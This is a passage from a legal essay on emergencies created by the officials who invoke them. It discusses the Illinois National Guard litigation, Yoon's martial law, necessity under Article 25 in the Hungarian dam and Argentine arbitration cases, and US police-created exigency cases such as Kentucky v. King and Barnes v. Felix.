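The statute lets a president call up the Guard in an invasion, in a rebellion or when he cannot otherwise enforce the law. Perry held that Illinois was likely to show that none of these conditions existed, and that courts could review the president's claim that one did, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Trump*. She did not rule that the government had lost its powers by causing the unrest, though her remark about the fire sounds like a contribution bar. The agents' part in the violence seems to have mattered as evidence, because it made the government's account of the danger less credible and made troops more likely to inflame the protests.

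This is a modest use of the government's role and easier to defend than a bar on declaring the emergency. Perry did not need to decide how much blame the agents deserved, and her reasoning would not have stopped the president from responding to a real rebellion. But her findings were preliminary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) was to last two weeks, and it did not bind Trump personally.

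A week later the Seventh Circuit left the ban on deployment in place but let the president keep the troops under federal control in the meantime. The ban affected about 500 troops, most of them from Illinois and Texas, according to WTTW News' *Appeals Court Upholds Federal Judge’s Temporary Order Blocking National Guard Deployment*.

In December 2025 the US Supreme Court also refused to let the deployment go ahead, over three dissents. Its reasons had little to do with events at Broadview, and it did not say who had created the threat there. The statute applies when the president cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces", and the majority thought that this probably meant the regular military. The government had not identified any authority for using the military to enforce the law in Illinois. The appeal was still open the following month, when Illinois asked the Seventh Circuit to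 affirm Perry's order and end the partial stay (Democracy Docket, *Motion Seeking Summary Affirmance and Vacatur of Partial Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026).

### Whether outsiders can be trusted to decide

Adrian Vermeule, who with Posner defends deference to the executive, attacks the rule against judging one's own cause in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). He points out that constitutions break the rule all the time, often for good reasons, because the institution with an interest in a question may also know the most about it or be able to act fastest. Taking the decision away from an interested official removes that official's bias but may make the decision slower or less informed.

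Outsiders can often decide fast enough if the question they must answer is simple. The South Korean Assembly voted within three hours of Yoon's declaration, and Perry ruled five days after Trump's order. The Greek inquiry and the Yoon trials took much longer because they had to reconstruct plans, motives or the state of a whole country. An outside body can usually determine quickly whether there is fighting in the streets and leave the question of who started it for a later vote or trial. Some dangers require a response in less than three hours, so nearly every version of this view lets the government act alone at first, which is also when it can do most to prevent anyone from overruling it.

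Access to information is a harder problem, because whoever creates an emergency usually holds the evidence about it. When North Korea complained about the drones, the ministry that could have explained them refused to confirm or deny anything. A committee with a right to see military orders might have learned more, which is a good argument for the opposition-led committees that Ackerman wanted. But such a committee only helps if officials hand over the right documents, and those who planned the flights had strong reasons to withhold them.

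Even courts that have the facts may defer to the government on whether an emergency exists. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights said that national authorities are in principle better placed than international judges to decide this, and it has usually accepted their word. National judges can be nearly as cautious. After Britain derogated from the Convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, the House of Lords ruled against the detentions in 2004. Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, but seven of those eight thought the government's response went too far. A government that has manufactured a crisis benefits considerably when a court examines only the response.

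The most serious objection is that the outsiders may be on the creator's side, or may already have been intimidated or locked up by him. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hitler's government used an emergency decree to arrest its opponents. A month later the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without parliament. The Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or in exile, and armed Nazis stood in the building. The majority was about 83 per cent of the votes cast, which would satisfy even Ackerman's highest threshold, but only about 69 per cent of all 647 seats. A rule that counts every elected member, whether or not the government has let them attend, is therefore much harder to cheat than one that counts only the votes cast.

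Outsiders can also be accused of having created the emergency. Yoon complained that the Assembly had paralysed his government, so on his account the body that voted to end martial law had caused the crisis. Both sides have usually contributed something to a political crisis, so if nobody who contributed may decide, each side can disqualify the other. The best reply is that declaring an emergency gives somebody exceptional powers, which an interested party may want badly, while ending one does not. When the Assembly voted to end martial law, it gained no powers it had lacked the day before. So it is reasonable to demand more independence from those who declare an emergency than from those who end it, although a legislature could still do serious harm by ending one while the danger is real.

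### If North Korea had fired back

Yoon was relatively easy to stop because North Korea did not respond. If it had shelled a border town in November 2024, the danger would have been real, and it would have been harder for each safeguard to stop him.

Under the Roman rule, Yoon would have had to hand command to someone else. That might have removed his reason for sending the drones, unless he could have chosen his defence minister, who had helped plan the scheme.

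The Assembly would probably have hesitated to end martial law while shells were falling. But Yoon's party held only 108 of its 300 seats, so under Ackerman's scheme he would have needed dozens of opposition votes to get emergency powers for the first two months, and more to extend them. The opposition might have agreed to a military response near the border but not to the decree he issued, which banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own. An international body applying the derogation rules could have made the same distinction, since shelling in the north does not require a government to close its parliament. Both the Assembly and the international body could have limited Yoon's use of the emergency without knowing about the drones.

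A judge in Perry's position would have found it harder to establish what caused the shelling. The agents at Broadview used force in public, in front of the people who later gave evidence against them, while the drone flights were a military secret. She might have suspected that Yoon had provoked the shelling, but proof would probably have had to wait until prosecutors could question the officers involved, which was unlikely while he was still president.

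## How much contribution is too much: Hungary's dam and Argentina's financial crisis

Even when a court knows exactly how an emergency began, it still has to decide how much a government can contribute to one before losing the right to claim the exception. Few governments plan a crisis the way two courts found Yoon had. Many more borrow too much or ignore a warning, and then face an emergency that events abroad also helped to cause. International law has an express rule for such cases, and between 2005 and 2016 a series of tribunals applied it to Argentina's financial crisis.

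### Article 25 and the rules beside it

The rule is in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts tend to treat them as a statement of the law. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. Even then, the state loses the plea if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

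The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) narrows this a little by requiring the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Neither the article nor the commentary on it mentions fault.

Two related defences, force majeure and distress, have a more lenient rule on contribution. Force majeure, as the International Law Commission (2001) defines it, is an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. Distress covers an official, such as the captain of a naval ship in a storm, who has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. A state that merely contributed to the situation keeps these defences, and loses them only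 if the situation is "due, either alone or in combination with other factors", to its own conduct. For example, a state may still plead force majeure if it contributed unwittingly, through something it did in good faith and might, in hindsight, have done differently, as long as this did not make the event any less unforeseen.

The Commission chose stricter wording for necessity because it wanted to limit that plea more than force majeure. A state that pleads necessity had a choice, while a state facing force majeure had none, and governments have abused the necessity plea. Germany used it to defend its occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. But the commentary blurs the difference, because it says that a state's role must be "substantial" to bar a plea of force majeure too. A tribunal therefore has to distinguish two kinds of substantial role without a measure for either.

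The ranking also has the odd result that a captain who enters foreign waters to save a crew of 20 benefits from the lenient rule, while a government that breaks a treaty to feed its population does not. The Commission is lenient about distress because it thinks saving lives should come first, and that reason seems to apply to the government as well.

When a plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27 still requires the state to resume its obligation as soon as the necessity ends. The article leaves open whether the state must also pay for any "material loss" it caused in the meantime. The Commission thought payment would be a proper condition in some cases, since otherwise a state could make an innocent neighbour bear the cost of protecting its interests.

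### Hungary's dam

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and then abandoned it, citing danger to the environment and water quality. Slovakia inherited the dispute from Czechoslovakia, and the International Court of Justice decided it in 1997.

The Court accepted that international law recognises necessity but rejected Hungary's plea. It was not convinced that stopping the project was the only option, because the parties had already done so much work and any problems might be dealt with in other ways. It added that even if Hungary had met the other conditions, it could not have relied on necessity, because it "had helped, by act or omission" to bring the situation about.

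Manton sets out the facts behind that finding. Hungary had known throughout that the project had to protect the environment, and the treaty reflected this. Hungary first slowed the work, partly for environmental reasons. Later, after scientific knowledge had advanced considerably, it asked to speed the work up, and soon afterwards stopped it.

Hungary's agreement to build the dams is weak evidence of contribution. It did contribute in one sense, since the peril it feared would have come from finishing them, but by that reasoning any state that discovers a danger in a treaty has contributed to it by signing. Hungary's request to speed up the work is stronger evidence, because Hungary made it when it was in a better position to know the risks. Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, objects that the Court merely inferred what Hungary had understood. Hungary disputed the inference,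 citing a scientific committee's view that the designers had not properly considered the environmental effects. The Court also did not connect its inference to any standard of contribution, and it had little need to, since Hungary had already lost on other grounds.

The finding has nevertheless been very influential. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, notes that the Court cited only the Commission's draft when it declared that the conditions for necessity, including this one, were customary law. The Commission then cited the Court to support the final text. Manton finds hardly any mention of a contribution bar in earlier international decisions, and notes that governments were divided when they discussed the draft at the United Nations in 1980. When Argentina's creditors and investors began to sue, arbitrators had almost no examples of how to apply the rule, although everyone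 accepted it.

### One crisis, opposite answers

Argentina's economy shrank by nearly 20 per cent between 1998 and 2002, and the government defaulted on its debt, the largest government default up to that time. Its emergency measures cost foreign companies money, and investors protected by treaties brought more than forty arbitrations. A separate tribunal heard each case, and none had to follow the others. By Diamond's count, only two of the tribunals that considered the contribution bar found that Argentina's part in causing the crisis did not rule out a necessity defence.

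The tribunals mostly agreed that policies at home and shocks from abroad had both played a part, but they drew different conclusions. In *Enron* (2007), the tribunal reasoned that since the burden did not fall entirely on outside factors, Argentina had "to an extent" made a substantial contribution. It relied heavily on the investor's economist, who had identified "misguided policies" beginning in the 1990s, and on the effects of those policies, which it thought had built up over a decade. Manton objects that if outside factors were not the whole cause, Argentina must have contributed something, but its contribution need not have been substantial.

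The *National Grid* tribunal (2008) asked whether policy had weakened the economy, and held that Argentina's policies had "created a fertile ground for the crisis to develop" and exposed the country to shocks from abroad. Unlike the other tribunals, it also counted the government's actions after the crisis began as part of Argentina's contribution, because it thought they had made the crisis worse.

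In *Impregilo* (2011), the majority considered whether a state's contribution had to involve fault and decided that it at least need not be intentional. A state could contribute through "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". If intention were required, the majority reasoned, a tribunal could apply the bar only by attributing underhand motives to several successive governments. The majority relied on Argentina's long failure to control its spending, its high public debt and its inflexible markets, which had left it unable to cope with outside shocks. Brigitte Stern, the arbitrator who disagreed, had not seen strong and convincing evidence that Argentina had contributed substantially. In another Argentine case, she asked whether the United States should be responsible for the worldwide sub-prime crisis because its securities regulator had not watched the banks closely enough.

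Argentina first succeeded on this point in *LG&E* (2006), where the tribunal found "no serious evidence in the record" that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. The tribunal had required the investor to prove the contribution, although a state must usually prove its own defence. The burden of proof matters a great deal here because the causes of a national economic collapse are hard to prove. The tribunal also observed that the government had "shown a desire" to reduce the severity of the crisis. This is poor evidence about the cause, since a government that had accidentally helped cause the crisis would also want to reduce its severity.

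*Urbaser* (2016) is the better reasoned of the two. The tribunal held that the bar applies if a state directed its actions towards the matter that produced the emergency, or if it "must have known" that its policies would lead to it. The tribunal accepted that years of policy had made Argentina vulnerable, and Argentina had lost *National Grid* on much the same finding. But it found no causal link between those policies and the emergency, and nothing in the state's earlier investment decisions that had revealed a threat on that scale.

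*Urbaser* and *National Grid* therefore disagree mainly about the law. A landowner who lets dry brush pile up makes any fire on his land worse, whoever lights it. The *National Grid* tribunal would count the brush as a contribution to the fire. The *Urbaser* tribunal would say the landowner contributed only if he lit the fire or must have known that it would start.

In *Continental* (2008), another tribunal avoided the choice by applying an emergency clause in the investment treaty instead of Article 25 and asking whether Argentina had acted reasonably. The tribunal decided that Argentina's own conduct did not prevent the country from relying on the clause, because the International Monetary Fund and other international bodies had supported its economic policies.

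### The Enron committee's question

Argentina applied to have the *Enron* award annulled. An annulment committee can set an award aside for serious defects, such as a tribunal's manifestly exceeding its powers, but it does not rehear the case. In July 2010 the committee annulled the award, in part because of how the tribunal had dealt with contribution. The tribunal had adopted the economic opinion of the investor's expert as if it settled a question of law. An economist can say whether a policy helped to cause a crisis, but the tribunal had to decide what kind of contribution, and how much, disqualifies a state under Article 25. Because it never did, the committee held that it had failed to apply the law.

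The committee then described how the bar might work. On what it called the most literal reading, any causal link is enough, however small, even if the state was not to blame and could not have foreseen the result. Colorado's old rule also ignored fault. Other readings require fault. The state might have to cause the emergency deliberately, or recklessness, negligence, or some lesser fault might be enough. The *Enron* tribunal seemed to have some kind of fault in mind, but it had not said which.

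The outcome of the Argentine cases depends almost entirely on which reading is chosen. On the literal reading, Argentina loses, because even its own economist accepted that it had played some role in the crisis. If the contribution must be deliberate, Argentina wins unless somebody shows that a government wanted the collapse or knew it was virtually certain. Whether the policies were sensible at the time matters much only under a standard of recklessness or negligence, and the International Monetary Fund's support is then strong evidence for Argentina. The commentary's requirement that a contribution be "substantial" disregards trivial contributions, but it would still bar a state from pleading necessity if it had done a great deal to cause a crisis without being at fault.

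### Whether any state could pass in a pandemic

Diamond argues that a pandemic makes the contribution bar almost impossible to satisfy. Under the International Health Regulations, the 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) must monitor disease, report serious outbreaks and maintain the capacity to respond. Human rights treaties add duties to protect life and health. If a state breaches a duty meant to prevent an emergency, a tribunal could naturally treat the breach as evidence that the state contributed to the emergency. Diamond cites the WHO's view that states generally do not comply with the Regulations, so nearly all of them could face that finding.

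He adds that preparing for a pandemic takes years of passing laws, writing plans and stockpiling masks and medicines. Since no tribunal has set a limit on how far back it may look, a failure in any of those years could count as a contribution. Conduct during the outbreak could count too. Many governments closed their borders during the COVID-19 pandemic without scientific support, and most of those that restricted travel failed to notify the WHO as the Regulations require. Diamond concludes that a bar almost no state could satisfy is unsound.

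He shows that a tribunal could reason this way, but not that it would have to. He acknowledges that neither the Commission nor the decided cases settle whether a breach of this kind amounts to contribution, and often it would not. For example, a government that closes its border without telling the WHO breaks the Regulations, but the failure to notify doesn't spread the virus.

Much also depends on what "the situation of necessity" means. If it means the pandemic, most states contributed very little, because the virus would have reached them anyway. If it means a shortage of hospital beds so severe that only a drastic measure could prevent mass deaths, many contributed a good deal. It was similarly unclear which event Robinson's driver had to be at fault for. The second meaning fits Article 25 better, which partly justifies Diamond's worry. A state is in a situation of necessity only when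 it has no lawful alternative, and a state with enough beds might have had one.

His conclusion is less convincing for a state that made no preparations. He says a tribunal could "correctly" find that such a state had wilfully ignored a known risk, and it is hard to see why a rule that bars its plea is defective. The injustice is in applying the same bar to a state that prepared sensibly but ran out of masks in the third month. A tribunal can avoid that injustice by distinguishing between degrees of contribution, without abolishing the bar.

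### Whether better courts would help

Sloane objects that nobody knows what the standard is. He thinks it will be rare for a state to have contributed nothing, so the outcome depends on how much contribution is too much, and on whether Article 25 is about conduct or fault. Roberto Ago, who wrote the Commission's first version of the rule, said the peril must be "entirely beyond the control" of the state. Sloane calls this requirement unreasonable, and it would prevent Argentina, Hungary and probably every other state from claiming necessity.

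Sloane tests the rule on NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, which Belgium defended before the International Court of Justice partly on grounds of necessity. Several scholars had argued that NATO governments contributed to the crisis in Kosovo through nearly a decade of inept policy. He asks whether, if they were right, the bar would forbid those governments to intervene even where this would save thousands of lives. The example is weaker as law than as ethics, because the Commission says that Article 25 does not settle whether such interventions are lawful. But it shows that the bar, uncomfortably, gives a government less freedom to stop a disaster the more it has done to cause it.

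Sloane attributes the confusion to institutions. National judges can gradually work out which degrees of fault matter because they have appeal courts and binding precedents, which international law mostly lacks. The Argentine awards fit his explanation. But appeal courts are not enough, since American states have them and still disagree about contribution. A supreme tribunal for investment cases would make the answers consistent, but its judges would still have to choose a test for how much contribution is too much.

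### Requiring fault

One fix is to apply the bar only to states that were at fault. Manton would limit it to states that intended their acts to produce the emergency or knew that they were virtually certain to. He borrows West Germany's 1980 example, in which a state carelessly fails to mark a newly discovered reef, a foreign oil tanker runs aground on it, and the oil threatens the coast. West Germany thought it would be unfair to forbid the state to bomb the wreck and burn the oil, as Britain had done with the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, but accepted that a state that had arranged the accident would be in a different position. Ago himself had doubts about applying the bar to a state that had merely followed "too lax a financial policy" and then found itself in extreme danger.

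Manton's rule would still bar some governments from pleading necessity. In *Von Pezold*, a case about the seizure of farms in Zimbabwe, the tribunal held that the state was "one of the primary instigators" of the situation it relied on, because it had supported the settlers who invaded the farms. According to Manton, the state supported the settlers to win their political support. Zimbabwe therefore did not manufacture an emergency in order to plead necessity, as the grand schemer does. It is closer to the arsonist who lights a forest out of malice, but Manton's rule covers both.

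The rule's weakness is that it treats a reckless government like a blameless one. A finance minister who gambles the country's reserves against all advice does not intend a collapse and may not think it virtually certain. Lowering the standard to negligence would cover him, but arbitrators would then have to decide which economic policies were unreasonable when adopted. The *Continental* tribunal asked what outside experts thought at the time. This is probably the fairest method available, though it excuses any mistake the experts shared.

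### Requiring foresight

Another possible fix is to ask whether the state foresaw the emergency. *Urbaser* offers some support for this test, as does the Court's emphasis on what Hungary knew about the environment. But the two decisions require very different levels of knowledge. Hungary knew that the dams carried risks, whereas the *Urbaser* tribunal asked whether Argentina must have known that a crisis would follow. Hungary might well have passed the *Urbaser* test.

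Neither version of the test works well for the most important emergencies. Every government knows that there will be another pandemic and another financial crisis, so nearly all of them would fail if foreseeing a risk were enough, but hardly any would fail if the test required knowledge that their own conduct would cause the emergency. A test of actual knowledge also gives governments a reason not to investigate risks. A ministry that never commissions a study of its flood walls would have a stronger claim than one that commissions a study and cannot afford all the repairs. A tribunal could avoid this by asking what the state should have foreseen, but that is close to asking whether it was negligent.

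Foresight may therefore work better as part of a test of fault. The Commission's commentary on force majeure already uses it this way. It protects a state that acted in good faith and whose conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. Article 25 could use the same wording with little effect on the rest of the Articles.

### Reducing relief in proportion

The third repair is to let the state's share of responsibility for the emergency affect how much compensation it pays. Neither Sloane nor Manton proposes this, but each supplies part of the idea. Sloane notes that national courts can allow a necessity defence in part. Manton shows that tribunals already have wide discretion over compensation and may consider the injured party's own role in the emergency. A rule of proportion would have them also consider the role of the state that pleads necessity.

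If an investor lost $100 million because of emergency measures and the tribunal held the state responsible for 40 per cent of the crisis, the state would pay $40 million and the investor would bear the rest. A state with no responsibility for the crisis would pay nothing.

The figure of 40 per cent is open to the objection that it is spurious, since arbitrators who cannot agree whether Argentina's contribution was substantial are unlikely to agree on a percentage. But their mistakes would cost less under a proportional rule. Suppose the current rule makes a state liable for everything once its share reaches half. If an arbitrator puts the share at 55 per cent when it was 45, the state owes $100 million instead of nothing. Under a proportional rule, the same mistake adds $10 million to what it owes.

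A more serious difficulty is that tribunals disagree about what a state owes when its plea succeeds, which is where the scale would have to start. The *LG&E* tribunal left the investor to bear its losses for the period of necessity, so under a proportional rule compensation could range from nothing to the whole loss. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) thought that Argentina would have had to compensate the investor even with a valid plea. If a blameless state must pay for the whole loss, a proportional rule cannot make a careless state pay more.

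A proportional rule also suits some obligations better than others. Hungary could not have built 40 per cent of a dam, although a court could have excused it from building and divided the costs. A state that engineers a crisis to escape a treaty should not be able to leave simply by paying full compensation, like the rich man who would gladly pay for his neighbour's crop. A proportional rule would therefore still need something like Manton's bar for deliberate contributions.

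### What would settle the choice

The choice depends first on who pays when a plea succeeds. A tribunal usually rules years after the emergency, and in investment cases the remedy is nearly always money. Refusing the plea therefore does not stop a government from rescuing its banks, whereas the farmer with the shotgun could stop the driver from making a firebreak. It affects who bears the cost of measures the state has already taken. If a state must compensate the people it harmed even when its plea succeeds, as Manton believes, careless governments gain little from the plea, and a bar limited to deliberate contributions is enough. But if success leaves the loss with investors or other states, that bar would let a reckless government pass the cost on to them, and there is a good case for reducing its relief in proportion to its contribution. Article 27 does not settle whether compensation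 is due after a successful plea, but states could do so in their treaties.

Whether proportional relief is workable also depends on whether arbitrators can measure contributions consistently. The Argentine awards are the closest thing to an experiment, and the results are discouraging, but the tribunals applied different tests, heard different experts and disagreed about who had to prove what. A fairer experiment would give several panels the same evidence and instructions, and compare the shares they assigned to the state. If most of the shares fell within a narrow range, proportional relief would be workable. If they varied as widely as the awards did, a cruder rule based on fault would be safer, because arbitrators are more likely to agree on whether a government meant to cause a crisis than on how much of it the government caused.

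## How far back to look: emergencies created by police

Some of the Argentine tribunals examined ten years of economic policy and found mistakes in it. The further back a court looks, the more likely it is to find something the claimant did wrong. But a court that looks only at the moment of danger will never find that the claimant caused it. American judges have had to choose between these approaches in cases about police officers, who may create a danger only seconds before responding to it with force.

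These cases arise under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, but they can enter without one in "exigent circumstances", for example when someone inside is destroying evidence. Shooting a person counts as a seizure, so it must also be reasonable. Officers usually defend a shooting by arguing that they or others were in immediate danger.

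### A knock at the door

After a man sold crack cocaine in a sting in Lexington, Kentucky, police followed him into an apartment building and lost sight of him. They didn't know which of two apartments he had entered. He was in the one on the right, but they smelled marijuana at the door on the left, so they banged on it and shouted that they were police. When they heard movement inside, they thought the occupants were destroying evidence and broke in. They found drugs and a man named Hollis King.

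Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the police could not rely on this emergency, because they should have foreseen that knocking would lead the occupants to destroy evidence. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. In *Kentucky v. King*, Justice Alito (2011) wrote that police may rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. Anyone may knock on a door, and he saw no evidence that the officers had demanded to be let in before they heard the noises.

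Alito thought foreseeability would be too unpredictable a test, since there is always some chance that a drug dealer will react to a knock by destroying drugs. King's lawyers proposed that police should lose the exception if they made a reasonable person believe they were about to force their way in. According to Courthouse News Service, Alito replied that officers would then struggle to know how loudly they could knock. He also pointed out that the occupants could have refused to open the door. If they tried to destroy evidence instead, he said, they had "only themselves to blame" (quoted in JURIST's *Supreme Court allows warrantless search when exigency is created by police*, 2011).

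Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, wrote that the decision gave police "a way routinely to dishonor the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement in drug cases". The officers had time to get a warrant before they knocked. She thought an emergency should excuse them from getting one only if it existed when they arrived, not if their conduct then prompted it.

Under Alito's rule, the officers' first act only has to be lawful. Their motives don't matter, and neither does how much time they had to get a warrant. A team that knocks in the hope of hearing a toilet flush can still use the exception. The rule would therefore protect Robinson's grand schemer, as long as his first act was lawful. It is easy to apply, but it gives almost no protection against manufactured emergencies.

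King eventually won on a different point, which was whether there had been an emergency at all. The US Supreme Court had only assumed there was one, and in 2012 Kentucky's Supreme Court held that prosecutors had not proved it, because people moving around an apartment make much the same noises whether or not they are destroying evidence. In his case, the requirement to prove an emergency restrained the police more than the inquiry into who had caused it.

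### Unlawful entry, reasonable shots

In October 2010, Los Angeles County deputies looking for a wanted man entered a backyard shack without a warrant and without announcing themselves. Angel Mendez and his pregnant girlfriend, Jennifer Garcia, were resting inside. Mendez kept a BB gun for shooting rats. As he moved it to get up, the deputies mistook it for a rifle and fired 15 shots. The couple survived, but Mendez lost part of a leg.

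According to SCOTUSblog, nobody disputed that the deputies acted reasonably at the moment they fired. The trial court still awarded the couple damages, because Mendez would not have picked up the gun if the deputies had obtained a warrant and announced themselves. The court was applying the "provocation rule" of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. SCOTUSblog's *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017) describes the rule as making otherwise reasonable force unreasonable if the officer had intentionally or recklessly provoked a violent confrontation and the provocation itself violated the Fourth Amendment.

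The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Ninth Circuit's provocation rule. In *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez*, Alito (2017) wrote that an earlier violation cannot make a later, reasonable use of force unreasonable. He objected that the rule required courts to "look back in time" for a different violation (quoted in JURIST's *Supreme Court overturns Ninth Circuit ‘provocation rule’*, 2017), and thought that each search or seizure needed its own analysis.

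According to the ABA Journal, Alito suggested that the couple might still recover damages from the deputies for injuries caused by the unlawful entry, potentially including the shooting. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld the award on that basis.

Alito's solution is close to Robinson's. Under both, the deputies can be liable for what their unlawful entry led to, even if the shots were reasonable. But Robinson would ask what the deputies had in mind when they entered, while a court deciding whether to award damages asks whether the injuries were a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the entry. Even if they were, officers may have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

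An earlier violation can defeat the exception in *King* but cannot make the force unreasonable in *Mendez*. One possible explanation is that different things are at stake. If police lose the right to search because they created the emergency, prosecutors may lose some evidence. A deputy who sees a gun pointed at him has only a moment to save his life, and it would be harsh to deny him the right to defend himself because he should have got a warrant. But this explanation is less persuasive when the only question is who should pay damages afterwards.

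The couple in *Mendez* could recover because entering the shack without a warrant was itself unlawful. But if an officer's first act is reckless and does not violate the Fourth Amendment, there may be no separate violation for which to award damages.

### Two seconds on a doorsill

That gap matters most in cases like the shooting of Ashtian Barnes. On 28 April 2016, Roberto Felix Jr., a traffic officer near Houston, Texas, stopped Barnes for unpaid tolls linked to his rental car. Barnes had no licence with him, and Felix said he smelled marijuana. When Felix told him to get out, Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix drew his gun and jumped onto the doorsill. He shouted at Barnes not to move and, two seconds after stepping onto the sill, fired the first of two shots into the car. He could not see inside because his head was above the roof. Barnes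 stopped the car and died at the scene.

Barnes's mother, Janice Barnes, sued Felix for using excessive force. The trial court and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for Felix under the "moment-of-threat" test. Under that test, they could ask only whether Felix was in danger when he fired, and he plainly was, because he was clinging to a moving car. They could not consider how he came to be on the car.

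Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion and a separate one criticising the test he had applied. He would have found the shooting unreasonable if the test had let him consider everything that happened. He thought that Felix had used lethal force before he was in any real danger, to stop a man with an unpaid toll from driving away.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moment-of-threat test. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges must consider all the relevant circumstances, with no time limit. The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can change how a reasonable officer would understand it.

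Her main example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), favoured the police. Officers shot a driver whose car had almost stopped after a chase that lasted more than five minutes and sometimes exceeded 100 miles per hour. His earlier driving gave them reason to believe that he would speed off again and endanger others, though someone who saw only the last few seconds might have thought the chase was over.

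Felix accepted that courts could look at earlier events. But he argued that they should not ask whether an officer's own mistake had created the need for deadly force, since an officer "doesn't lose his right to defend himself" by making a mistake. Kagan declined to decide this because the lower courts had not considered it. The Court therefore settled how far back judges may look, but left open whether they may count Felix's decision to step onto the car against him.

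### After *Barnes*

When the case returned to the Fifth Circuit, Felix won again. In September 2025, Higginbotham wrote for the court that both the step onto the car and the shots were reasonable. If Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes might have hit him with the car or started a dangerous chase in rush-hour traffic. On the sill, Felix could at least hold on and order him to stop. The court relied heavily on Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion in the Supreme Court, in which he argued that an officer has no safe choice when a driver flees, because letting him go, chasing him, shooting at the tyres and jumping onto the car could all endanger someone.

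Higginbotham did not explain why he had changed his mind. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fomby and Fomby (2026) asked the Supreme Court on Janice Barnes's behalf to hear the case again. They argued that the appeals court had decided a question none of the parties had asked it to decide, without full written arguments, and had in effect allowed officers to shoot any driver who might flee. That probably overstates the ruling, since Felix was hanging from an accelerating car. But the court did treat Barnes as a deadly threat to other drivers mainly because he was leaving, whereas the driver in *Plumhoff* had already shown how dangerous he was.

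The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) refused to hear the case in April. The National Police Association (2026) took this as upholding its position on self-defence, but refusing to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. The Fifth Circuit also left Kagan's question unanswered, because it thought the step was reasonable and so didn't need to say what would have followed if it had been reckless.

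Other courts have since found that *Barnes* changed little, or have divided sharply over police shootings. The Eighth Circuit reconsidered the case of an officer who had shot a man with a projectile launcher, and again refused him immunity. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the court said it had never applied the moment-of-threat test. In December 2025, another panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025) reversed a judgment in favour of an officer who had killed a fleeing man in Lake Worth, Texas. The full court voted nine to eight against rehearing the case. In dissent, Judge Ho (2026) objected that officers would have to stand trial for what he considered reasonable force, used in good faith to protect the public.

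A footnote in the Fifth Circuit's *Barnes* opinion shows how much appeals courts had disagreed about danger that officers create. The Sixth Circuit had said that deadly force may be excessive if an officer unreasonably puts himself in harm's way. The Tenth Circuit asked whether the officer's "reckless or deliberate conduct" during the arrest had contributed to the need for force. The Fourth Circuit had called an officer's role in creating the danger irrelevant. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Barnes*, the Fourth Circuit can no longer exclude all earlier events, but the decision does not clearly stop it from treating the officer's fault as irrelevant.

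How a court judges Felix's step onto the car depends heavily on which rule it applies. *King* concerned a search, but its test can be adapted to a shooting.

| Rule | What matters about the officer's first act | Felix's step onto the car |
|---|---|---|
| Moment-of-threat test, rejected in 2025 | Nothing | Irrelevant |
| *King* | Whether it violated the Fourth Amendment or threatened to | Defeats his defence only if the step was unlawful |
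| Provocation rule, rejected in 2017 | Whether it was a separate violation that intentionally or recklessly provoked violence | Makes the shooting unreasonable if the step meets both conditions |
| *Mendez* | Whether it was a separate violation that caused the injury | Allows a separate claim if the step was unlawful |
| *Barnes* | How it affects a reasonable officer's view of the situation | Part of the background, but its weight as a mistake is undecided |
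| Tenth Circuit's approach | Whether it was reckless or deliberate and contributed to the need for force | Counts against him if the step was reckless |

### Hindsight and the search for fault

The best argument for looking back is that the danger may result from the officer's own choice. Once Felix was on the car's sill, he had good reason to fear for his life, so a court that considered only what happened from then on could hardly rule against him, even if he had had no good reason to climb onto the car. If an officer could have avoided a danger without much burden on anyone else, a court should be able to ask why he didn't.

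The main objection to looking further back is hindsight, but a court can avoid it by judging each decision on what the officer knew when he made it. Kavanaugh warned against judges picking apart a split-second decision in the quiet of their chambers, knowing how it turned out. A court can make that mistake even when it looks at only two seconds, if it uses information the officer didn't have. For example, police later found a loaded gun under Barnes's seat. Felix did not know about it, so it cannot help to justify either the shots or his step onto the car.

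Judging officers on their earlier decisions can also be fairer. The officers in Lexington and the deputies outside the shack had time to consider getting a warrant, so the argument about split-second choices does not apply to those decisions, even if it applies to what they did next. Felix's case is harder because he had only about a second to decide whether to step onto the car.

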